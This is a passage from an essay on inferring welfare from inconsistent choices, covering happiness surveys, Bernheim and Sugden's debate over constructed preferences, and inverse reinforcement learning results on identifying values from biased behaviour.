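In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) investigated what people are trying to achieve when they choose. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. The survey used 13 hypothetical decisions, including one between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and allows about 6. It asked people which job they thought they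 would choose and which would give them a happier life. Some versions asked about life satisfaction or day-to-day feelings instead of happiness. The study also asked which option people would want themselves to choose.

The table gives results for people who answered both questions. The Cornell percentages leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Decision (A or B) | Group | Same answer to both questions | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
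|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | Denver | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Telephone | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Cornell | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Concert or duty | Denver | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| Concert or birthday | Cornell | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Visiting family or saving money | Cornell | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Interesting or practical career | Cornell | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange | Cornell | 95% | 3% | 2% |

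In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the option people said they would choose was the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The researchers included a choice between an apple and an orange to check their method, because they expected people to choose the fruit they would enjoy more. Agreement was lower for more important decisions, and lowest in scenarios based on decisions that students themselves had listed as important.

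In all seven scenarios in which one option offered more money, people gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. In some versions, students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped most to explain their choices, beyond their own expected happiness. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice.

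The results offer some support for Sen. When choosing between a concert and a birthday, 15% of students would have gone to the birthday although they expected to be happier at the concert. But when the choice was between a concert and a duty, more people chose the concert while expecting to be happier doing the duty than the reverse. So people who sacrifice happiness do not always do so out of duty.

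To test whether people gave matching answers to seem consistent, or mismatched ones through carelessness, the researchers asked some respondents only one of the two questions and surveyed 230 students twice, weeks or months apart. The estimates changed, but the general agreement and the systematic differences both remained. However, all the choices were hypothetical and the survey measured predicted happiness, so we can't infer from it how closely people's choices correspond to the feelings they later have.

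A defender of experienced utility can accept these results and say that the students who would take the practical career are making a mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues think that people choosing between options give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel, which could explain the mistake. But the students may also care about things other than their own happiness, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations. Kahneman himself eventually gave up on happiness, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

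The difference matters when economists use happiness surveys to value things that have no market price. Suppose airport noise lowers people's happiness by as much as losing $2,000 would. If money counts for twice as much in their choices as in their happiness, they would pay only $1,000 to avoid the noise.

### Whether happiness reports can replace choices

Bernheim replies that people also construct their reports of happiness when asked, as his cases of wine at a party and of the colostomy patients suggest. He considers whether broader questions, such as those about satisfaction with life, would solve the problem. They may bring more of life into the answer, but they don't determine how much weight each part gets. If Norma's parents used to tell her she must feel very satisfied whenever she finished something difficult, she may say soda would be more satisfying than wine because choosing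 soda takes willpower.

People may also be reluctant to admit that they are unhappy. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although such ratings were common for past happiness. The researchers also asked one group how happy they would feel after some misfortune, and another how happy they would *say* they felt. The second group gave higher numbers. These preliminary results suggest that people know their reports are skewed.

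Asking people how they feel at random moments avoids some of these problems, but someone still has to combine the ratings. Suppose one three-day trip rates 5, 5 and 5, and another rates 2, 5 and 9. If every day counts equally, as in Kahneman's sum, the second trip scores higher, 16 to 15. If each day counts half as much as the day before, the first scores higher, 8.75 to 6.75. We can't work out from the ratings which rule to use. Asking people to include their feelings about the future doesn't help. Someone who dreads next week's operation feels bad today, but her dread is different from the weight next week should have in judging her life as a whole. Bernheim can't think of a question that would elicit that weight without asking what she would choose.

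This is a strong case against replacing choices with happiness scores. It doesn't prove that people choose well, nor does Bernheim claim that they do. If a hungry shopper buys a snack because she wrongly expects to enjoy it later, Bernheim would count this as a poor judgment about means and look for a choice she made with a better forecast. Evidence that people mispredict what they will enjoy is therefore a reason to discount particular choices. To reject choice altogether, an analyst would also have to accept that only feelings matter for welfare, a philosophical claim that neither surveys nor choices can settle.

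### Preferences made up on the spot

The third objection is that people may have no stable preferences for an analyst to discover. Many psychologists think people *construct* their preferences, meaning that they form a ranking only when they face a choice or a question. Bernheim finds this plausible. At a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased about his work, worried about a quarrel with a relative, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite. He has no overall feeling that combines these. If someone asks how he is doing, he has to weigh them, and he may weigh them differently depending on what he is paying attention to.

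It would also be impractical for a person to keep a finished ranking in memory. Fanciullo cites John Pollock's calculation that storing a preference between every pair of things would take more separate facts than there are particles in the universe. About 600 facts about desires could serve the same purpose.

Even consistent choices don't prove that a person has a ranking in her head. Bernheim mentions work by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti on people who choose by checklist. Suppose a diner narrows a menu to the vegetarian dishes, then to the cheap ones, then to the warm ones, skipping any test that would rule out every remaining dish. She never compares dishes overall, but she chooses exactly as if she gave each dish 4 points for being vegetarian, 2 for being cheap and 1 for being warm, and then picked a dish with the most points.

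Analysts who want to correct people's mistakes seem to need more than this. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, and the shell distorts its wishes on their way out. We can set out the argument like this:

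1. To call a choice a mistake, the analyst needs a preference that the person would have revealed if she had made no error.
2. Such preferences can guide him only if correct reasoning would lead her to a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on context.
3. Psychology gives no reason to think that it would.

In the usual example, cafeteria customers are more likely to take whatever food is at eye level, even though few of them care where it is placed. A common explanation is that the position of the food directs their attention. This explains their choice equally well whether the food at eye level is fruit or cake, so it does not require assuming an inner agent who wanted fruit all along.

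Sugden also questions whether a perfectly rational customer would choose consistently. She might want tasty, cheap and healthy food without an exact view of how much taste is worth how much health. If so, letting the position of the food decide need not be an error. Thoma replies that rationality might still require the customer to settle on one ranking and stick to it, since otherwise someone might exploit her changes of mind. But if she picks that ranking arbitrarily, an analyst can't work out which one she would pick and has no reason to impose a ranking on a customer who hasn't picked one.

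Some defenders of correcting people's choices think these conceptual problems matter little in practice. According to Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein answers in effect that people's errors are so obvious that nobody needs to define error. Sugden finds this frustrating because Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler claim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which requires some account of what people's own judgment is.

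### Judging a choice by the desires behind it

Thoma agrees with much of the criticism but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach can be defended against it. She begins with a dilemma for economists who measure welfare by hidden preferences. If these preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against a preference they actually have, which is implausible. If they are only what a person *would* prefer under ideal conditions, they may have nothing to do with what that person wants now. For example, even if someone who knew everything would no longer want to read or learn, an ignorant person could still have an interest in learning.

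She avoids the dilemma by judging choices against desires instead of preferences. Cafeteria customers want food that is tasty, healthy or cheap, but they don't arrive with a ranking of all the snacks. They construct a preference from these desires when they choose. In her example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because he doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. The vegetarian has made a mistake by his own standards, and the analyst can say so without supposing that he secretly ranked the pie first.

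When a customer takes chocolate on one day and a banana on another because someone has moved the snacks, neither choice has to be a mistake. Each may be a permissible way of combining her desires, so it may be indeterminate which snack is better for her. P*, the ranking that counts only uncontradicted choices, likewise ranks neither above the other. Thoma's proposal also explains why uncontradicted choices deserve more trust. If the customer always leaves the liquorice, it probably does worse on any reasonable weighting of what she wants.

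Sugden answers that the customer's desires may depend on context as much as her choices do. People tend to overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, so someone looking at a cake may temporarily care more about taste. This is a good reason not to expect a complete ranking, but it does less damage to the mince pie example, because the customer wants something sweet and meatless at the moment she passes over the pie. Sugden accepts that correcting the error may be unobjectionable in some simple cases, such as Norma and her boxes of fruit. He also admits that he was unfair in his book to call Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of inconsistent choices "rather unhelpful".

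The disagreement is over harder cases, such as the experiment on compound interest, which used people's valuations of a fixed payment to correct their valuations of an equivalent growing investment. Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and that neither is more correct. He also doubts that ordinary people separate the facts about a payout from how they feel about waiting for it. He thinks it is a kind of elitism to infer mistakes in everyday decisions from ignorance of financial mathematics.

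The comparison with languages overlooks that a person can understand one language and not the other. If she applies simple interest to the growing investment, she is wrong about what she will receive, however she usually thinks about money. A defender of the method could also test whether the two descriptions serve her equally well. If she would pay to learn the final sum when she has only the rate, but would pay nothing to learn the rate when she has the final sum, then in her own judgment the sum is the information she needs. Sugden's objection is stronger against an analyst who skips such questions and tests only her mathematics.

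If we defer to people out of respect for their autonomy, even when they are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it is not clear why we should overrule them when they are wrong about means. Thoma leaves this problem open. Someone who accepts this argument may object to any correction, no matter how good the evidence of error is.

Constructed preferences therefore undermine the search for one complete ranking behind a person's choices. An analyst can still rely on the points where her informed choices agree, but he has to justify doing so without claiming that they reveal her true preferences.

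### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden himself draws a more radical conclusion. His *opportunity criterion* ranks the menus people choose from, not the options on them. Under it, a person is better off with a larger menu that contains everything on the smaller one, whether or not her choices are consistent. Norah is better off with a choice between an apple and a Snickers than with an apple alone, even if nobody, including Norah, can say which she will want.

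Sugden compares this to saving for a pension at 30. You can tell that a larger pension would be better for you without knowing whether at 75 you will want to spend it on a cruise, care, your children or a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser who recommends the larger pension doesn't need to judge what should matter in your life. Sugden likewise addresses his advice to citizens considering which institutions would serve them, not to a planner who wants to maximise their welfare. He says that opportunity comes before welfare when advising citizens, because people use opportunity to pursue whatever matters to them.

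As Thoma notes, the criterion leaves many menus unranked. It can't compare a menu of apples and pears with one of apples and plums, because neither contains the other. Bernheim raises a related complaint about Sugden's version for whole markets, which an economy either satisfies or fails. Sugden accepts this limitation and sketches an extension that considers what groups of people could achieve by trading with one another. Suppose two islands with separate competitive markets begin to trade. The groups that can trade now include people from both islands, so collective opportunity increases. But if bread becomes more expensive on one island, someone there who buys a lot of it may have fewer options than before.

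The criterion also doesn't help when a planner has to pick one item. If he is ordering Norah's snack, he can't use a ranking of menus to decide what to order. Where he can let her choose, however, he no longer needs to decide which of her conflicting choices reflects her welfare.

People who want protection from their own later choices pose a more difficult problem. Suppose that when Norah orders the apple, she asks the planner not to bring any chocolate. The criterion ranks the menu with the Snickers higher, although she asked for the smaller one. Sugden could reply that letting her make a binding order gives her an extra option today. But it would also remove an option next week, so her menu would be larger when she orders and smaller when she eats, and the criterion doesn't determine which menu matters more.

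Sugden concedes that he says little in his book about people who acknowledge a self-control problem, apart from expressing a "perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are. The evidence on this is mixed. The grocery customers were willing to give up later exchanges, which suggests that wanting fewer options is not rare, but in the gym experiment some people accepted restrictions for puzzling reasons.

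Extra options can also be unwelcome when self-control is not a problem. In the sharing games run by Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, merely knowing that a better-paid option had existed made people worse off by the researchers' measure. Sugden would probably answer that he recommends opportunity as something for citizens to agree on, not as a measure of how they feel.

Bernheim suggests that much of the economics Sugden criticises could also be presented as advice to citizens. Sugden accepts this only if people acknowledge the errors a policy is meant to correct. Most consumers would probably admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who makes insurers display the important clauses. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules for cars on the grounds that buyers neglect running costs, but Sugden thinks this argument can't justify the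 rules to buyers unless they agree that they neglect those costs. This requirement resembles Ferreira's proposal to ask people which of their choices they confirm, although Sugden doesn't think a person needs to endorse her choices at a higher level to be autonomous.

Other critics think that giving people more options is not enough. Dold and Rizzo's *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021) argues that Sugden neglects how options can shape people's preferences and whether people have the abilities they need to handle a choice. The charge about the inner rational agent is also still disputed. Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023) holds that its force depends on what purified preferences are supposed to be, and *Preferences versus opportunities* treats the choice between the two approaches as unresolved and important for policy. In a forthcoming paper, Fanciullo thinks his distinction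 between two senses of "preference" explains why both Hausman's and Sugden's views are attractive.

Dold and Rizzo's example of a small German town shows that Sugden can't entirely avoid deciding which choices count. A hypermarket opens outside the town. Residents may wish they could stay away, because they fear what it will do to their tastes, but still shop there because it is cheap and has a wide selection. They might also vote to keep it out, then shop there if it opened anyway. Sugden says he addresses people as market participants and doesn't claim that their preferences as shoppers have more authority than their preferences as voters. But the town has to either admit the hypermarket or keep it out, and either way it follows one of the residents' conflicting choices and overrules the other.

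## Inferring values from behaviour that contradicts itself

Like the town, a program that learns what people want by watching what they do has to give some of their choices more weight than others when those choices conflict, even if its designers never discussed which. Most methods of reward inference belong to a field called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, it starts with someone's actions and infers a reward function that would explain them.

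### From choice frequencies to values

To work backwards, the program needs a *behavioural model*, a rule for what a person with given values would do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe *Boltzmann rationality* as one of the most common. It assumes that people choose better options more often but not always, and that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. With two snacks,

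P(healthy) = e^(λh) / (e^(λh) + e^(λu))

where h and u are the values of the healthy and the unhealthy snack, and λ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If λ is 0 she picks at random, and if λ is very large she almost never picks the worse snack. If she picks the healthy snack with probability p, we can rearrange the formula to get

λ × (h − u) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Her choices reveal only the product on the left, so a person with a strong preference who chooses carelessly looks the same as a person with a weak preference who chooses carefully. For simplicity, we set λ to 1.

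Suppose one person chooses fruit with a probability of 50% a week ahead and 20% on the day, matching the rounded shares of people who chose fruit in the Amsterdam experiment.

| Choices the program learns from | Share healthy | Inferred advantage of the healthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| Made a week ahead | 50% | 0 |
| Made on the day | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 35% | −0.62 |

The program infers that she is indifferent, that she clearly prefers the unhealthy snack, or something in between. The in-between result depends on how many of the choices were made in advance. If four fifths were made a week ahead, the pooled share is 44% and the inferred advantage is −0.24. If only one fifth were, the inferred advantage is −1.05. So a program that learns from weekly grocery orders and one that learns from vending machine purchases could infer different values for the same person, even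 if nobody decided that one kind of choice is a better guide.

Treating group shares as individual probabilities is a simplification, because half of the office workers may have firmly wanted fruit while the other half firmly did not, leaving nobody indifferent. The same difficulty still arises for a single person who orders fruit half the time but takes it only a fifth of the time.

### What more data can settle

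Collecting more choices makes each of these estimates more precise. The standard error of the −1.39 is 0.25 after 100 choices on the day and 0.025 after 10,000. The estimate from advance choices narrows around 0 in the same way. With enough data, the program can estimate both numbers almost exactly, but it still has no basis for choosing between them.

A better statistical model can predict both kinds of choice. The designer could let the program estimate one underlying value and a separate distortion for each occasion. But then several solutions fit equally well:

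| Underlying advantage of the healthy snack | Distortion a week ahead | Distortion on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| −1.39 | +1.39 | 0 |
| −0.69 | +0.69 | −0.69 |

In every row, the value and the distortion add up to 0 a week ahead and −1.39 on the day, so all three solutions predict shares of 50% and 20%. The first treats the choice on the day as the mistake, the second treats the order made a week ahead as the mistake, and the third treats both as partly mistaken. Observing more snack choices on these two occasions could not distinguish between them.

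Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to the replies, often with the same formula. Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer to a cautious one 70% of the time at first glance, but only 30% of the time after checking the facts. The inferred advantage of the confident answer is 0.85 from the first judgments and −0.85 from the second. If the developer pools the two sets equally, the advantage is 0 and the reward model gives both answers the same score, although the rater favoured a different one in each set. Here the developer at least has a reason to favour the later judgments, because the rater knew more when she made them.

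### Assumptions that choices can't supply

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices don't reveal welfare even if the person never makes a mistake and the analyst can observe as many choices as he likes. Their extreme example is a person choosing between cake and a painful early death. Suppose her well-being is 3 if death is her only option. If she can also have cake, it is 2 if she takes the cake and 1 if she chooses death. She will take the cake whenever she can, yet she would be best off if death were unavoidable. Nobody believes that anyone is like this, but her choices are the same as those of someone who simply likes cake, so we have to rule it out by common sense.

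*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) sets out the two assumptions economists usually use to exclude such cases. The first is that a person is rational, meaning she chooses the option from any menu that makes her happiest given that menu. The second is that an option makes her equally happy whatever else was on the menu. Together they imply that removing options she didn't choose never changes her choice. People often violate this condition, so at least one of the assumptions must sometimes be false, but choices alone don't reveal which.

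An analyst can still infer both preferences and mistakes from choices by assuming something about one of them, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's example with the coin and the fruit. The same method can show which set of options is better for a person. Suppose a person can bet on coin A, which has just come up heads three times. One bet pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She is convinced that tails is due, so she takes the second bet, which is worth $102.50 on average, instead of the first, which is worth $105. On a fresh coin B, each bet pays a dollar less on its worse side. She has no false belief about this coin, so she takes the better bet, worth $104.50 on average. She is therefore better off when she can bet only on coin B. If she could pick the coin herself, she might well pick A, because it pays more and she thinks she can predict it.

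A critic could explain the same bets without assuming a mistake by supposing that she enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that this fits the data. They prefer to explain the bets as a mistake because that lets us predict what she will do in new situations, whereas the critic has to invent a new taste each time. This is a good reply for coins because we know the true odds independently of her behaviour, but nobody has a comparable fact about how much a Snickers should matter to Norah.

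Bernheim's rival interpretations of the present-bias formula create the same difficulty. Three analysts could use the same program, which predicts Norah's choices perfectly, and still disagree about which snack to bring her. One who blames her inconsistency on temptation would bring the apple, and one who blames it on excessive worry about the future would bring the Snickers. One who sees her choices as a bargain between two parts of her would not rank either snack above the other.

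### Why simplicity doesn't separate values from mistakes

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this rule isn't enough to identify an irrational person's preferences from her behaviour. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and errors. A pair explains her behaviour if p(R) is what she does.

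If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner will produce that behaviour from that reward function. A program that acts on its guess at the reward function can therefore serve the person very badly. Its *regret* is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved, measured by the person's true values. Whatever the program does, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and by which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

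Norah's case is small enough to write out the pairs in full.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Apple 1, Snickers 0 on both occasions | Picks the better snack in advance and the worse one on the day |
| Temptation with the signs reversed | Apple −1, Snickers 0 on both occasions | Picks the worse snack in advance and the better one on the day |
| Perfect rationality | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Always picks the option with the higher reward |
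| Perfect irrationality | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Always picks the option with the lower reward |
| No values at all | 0 for everything | Orders the apple and takes the Snickers regardless of reward |

Every row reproduces Norah's behaviour exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the last three rows contain little else, because each consists of a list of what she does and a short instruction for using it. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be, but nobody would want a machine to act on them. The last row, for example, implies that nothing matters to her.

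The second row comes from reversing the sign of every reward in the first and having the planner treat each reward as its opposite. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. This method works on any such explanation and makes it only slightly longer, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. In Norah's case, the reversed explanation is that she wants the Snickers and wrongly orders the apple. This isn't far-fetched, and the analyst who distrusts her planning believes it.

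All this assumes that the program already has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help. The proof depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a sufficiently odd language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They also considered measures that count running time as well as length, and the explanation with no values was still among the simplest.

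They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is usually more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate and how much it affects what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the explanation would contain information about whoever wrote it. These reasons are plausible, but even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish between the first two rows.

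People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would suffice. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it means that somebody has to choose the assumptions, and that a program can't discover them by watching more closely.

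### Building the bias into the program

Some researchers had already tried the direct approach of telling the program which biases to expect. In an early example, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that considers people who may have false beliefs or conflicting preferences over time. It models the second kind of person by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d periods away has the weight

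1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures how impatient she is. If k is 1 and a period is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 to her now, so she takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = $3.23, so at that distance she prefers to wait.

What she does depends both on the formula and on whether she foresees her change of mind. A *naive* person plans as if her later self will weigh things as she does now, while a *sophisticated* person correctly predicts what her later self will choose. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch on a small map. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

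Evans and colleagues' program starts with a range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and carelessness. It then calculates how probable each one is, given the observed route. It infers from Alice's route that she is either very careless or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to make her walk past the shop.

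In another test, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. A program that allows only for random carelessness inferred that she prefers doughnuts. The program that allows for temptation inferred that she prefers the café, though with a probability of only 0.59, even though she went there less often.

The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants who knew that the walker usually went to the café rated temptation as the best explanation, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it. In the second, 71 participants had no such background, and Beth's map showed a noodle shop that was closed. These participants explained the routes more often by a false belief or a simple preference than by conflicting preferences over time, and the program ranked the explanations in much the same way. In the third, 50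 people saw two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café, and 54% concluded that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 independent answers would be about 14. The result is compatible with an even split under either margin.

The experiments show that a program can reproduce some everyday judgments about temptation, but they can't show that those judgments are correct. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a standard other than human opinion. Their program also contains a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It defines a person's preferences as her utility before discounting, which amounts to adopting the long-run criterion. Someone who thinks people enjoy life most when they stop planning could accept every calculation about Alice and still conclude that she was right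 to have the doughnut.

### What a present-biased person's behaviour leaves open

Even if the designer adopts the long-run criterion and knows exactly how the person discounts, the program may still be unable to work out what is best for her. It would have to infer her reward function from her behaviour and then remove the discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that this is generally impossible with behaviour from a single environment, no matter how much of it the program observes.

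They begin with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership gives her −1, exercising gives her −16, and enjoying the results gives her 30, each one step after the last. With k equal to 1, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

to her before she buys, which is better than the 0 she gets by going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. If she is naive, she buys the membership and never uses it. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't buy it. If she is resolute, like DesRoches' Joe, she buys it and exercises. One reward function thus leads to three different patterns of behaviour, and Skalse and Abate leave open which of them best describes real people. A program that sees someone walk past the gym can't tell whether she doesn't care about exercise or cares about it and knows herself.

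A simpler case shows why the program can't remove the discounting even if it is told which type of person made the choices. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a reward of a now and a reward of b one step later. If she discounts hyperbolically with k equal to 1, she acts as if the immediate reward were better by a − b/2.

| | Immediate reward a | Later reward b | Apparent advantage, a − b/2 | Advantage without discounting, a − b |
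|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4 | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Second person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the Boltzmann model with λ = 1, both people take the immediate reward 73% of the time. If future rewards are not discounted, only the first person would be better off waiting. The program could not tell the two apart from these choices, however many it observed.

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers nearly every environment in which what a person does now affects what she can do next, provided the task ends after a limited number of steps. For any reward function, there is another that fits her behaviour equally well but leads to a different prediction of what she would do with a different discount factor for the first step. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from behaviour in principle, so a better algorithm would not help.

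Observing choices at a second delay might distinguish the two people, although no number of choices at the first delay could. Suppose they have to choose one step earlier, so that the rewards are one and two steps away. The first person now compares 4/2 with 6/3, which are equal, and takes the sooner reward 50% of the time. The second person compares 1/2 with 0 and takes the sooner reward 62% of the time. This difference distinguishes them only if the program has a correct model of how they discount and the rewards don't change between the two occasions. Strack and Taubinsky's examples show how easily the second condition can fail.

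If the program never sees any plans, it has less evidence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that someone who abandons a plan leaves no trace of it in her behaviour. They investigate which patterns of behaviour can still refute a theory of how she chooses. Suppose a diner first picks one of two cafés and then a dish. Both cafés normally serve soup, salad and cake. One day the second café has run out of cake, and she goes there and has soup. Another day the first café has run out of cake, and she goes there and has soup.

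These choices rule out a naive planner with stable preferences. On the first day she must have preferred some plan for soup or salad at the second café to anything at the first, and on the second day she must have preferred soup or salad at the first café to anything at the second. No single ranking allows both. A sophisticated diner could easily make these choices, because she may be avoiding the café where she knows she would order cake. So an observer can sometimes detect foresight without seeing a plan.

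It is harder to measure how present-biased someone is. Echenique and Tserenjigmid examine an earlier method by Blow, Browning and Crawford, which tests whether a consumer's spending satisfies the equations that a sophisticated present-biased person's spending would have to satisfy. They prove that spending can pass this test even when no such person would have chosen it. In some cases, the data determine β and the ordinary discount factor δ exactly, yet the method would also accept a δ of 1, which means no ordinary discounting. An analyst who used these estimates to judge the consumer's welfare could be relying on preferences the consumer can't have.

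Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, find conditions under which an automated investment adviser can infer from a client's behaviour both how much she values money and how she weighs different dates. They assume that she invests and spends optimally by her own standards, and that the weight she gives a future date stays fixed as it approaches. An adviser could therefore use this for a client who gives extra weight to the year her children start university, but not for one who plans to save and then spends the money.

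### When the model of the person is wrong

No designer will have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the values inferred from it. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred values. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the program observes. They note that real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

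The good news requires an assumption about how choice probabilities respond to values, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it rules out a person who becomes less likely to choose chocolate as its value rises and then more likely again as it rises further. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

where c measures how strongly choices respond to values. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred values can be. In tests with simple grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, including some with data from real players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred values.

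This result is less reassuring when the error isn't small. Suppose Norah's true values make her indifferent between the snacks, and temptation lowers her chance of taking the healthy one to 20%. A program that ignores temptation would predict 50% from the same values. The divergence is then about 0.19, while the squared error in the inferred value is 1.39², or about 1.9, ten times as large. With two options and λ at 1, c can't exceed 0.25, so even at best the theorem allows a squared error eight times the divergence. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of values best explains the data, so their theorem doesn't cover the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

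Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they work out exactly how far a person's behaviour may depart from the standard models before a program draws false conclusions about her values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even a very mild departure can lead to very large errors. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' guarantee, which holds only for people whose choices respond smoothly to their values. A designer who wants to rely on the guarantee has to check whether that is true of the people and decisions in question. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it isn't.

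### Assumptions, questions and other evidence

Designers have to make assumptions about human error, so they should prefer ones they can test. Bernheim's definition of a mistake is useful because it requires evidence that the person misunderstood her options. A program could check whether a shopper didn't know the price or had confused two products, and if so, give her choice less weight. Knowing a person's bias can even make her behaviour more informative. Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues in which a program with a correct model of a person's irrationality learned more from her than from a perfectly rational person. For instance, a program could infer from Beth's detour that the café is worth a longer walk to her, which it could not infer if she had taken a direct route.

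Letting the program learn the biases itself is less promising. Shah and colleagues tried this with demonstrations from many similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The obvious alternative is to ask people, as Ferreira recommends. Suppose 70% of the office workers would say they want themselves to choose fruit. If the program treated these answers as choices, it would infer an advantage of +0.85 for the healthy snack, higher than either set of actual choices implies. But answering a question is also behaviour, so the program needs a model of how answers relate to values. People may say what sounds respectable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes what people say about their values. Answers can still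 be useful if the designer decides in advance what role they play. Ferreira uses them to determine which choices count, which gives a program the kind of assumption it lacks.

A researcher might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She matches his bet, either because she wants his money or because she loves him, thinks his hand is even stronger and wants him to win. Her action is the same in both cases, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether she bets when she expects to win or to lose. This requires knowing which part of the procedure represents winning, and nobody can yet identify that in a human brain.

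Combining kinds of evidence helps most when each addresses a different ambiguity. Choices at several delays can separate reward functions that look the same at one delay, and questions about facts can expose misunderstandings. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend adding measures of happiness, which can show whether a person is better off with a smaller menu when her choices can't. Bernheim's doubts about happiness reports apply here too, but the approach he developed with Kim and Taubinsky avoids some of them by using choices to decide how much each feeling counts.

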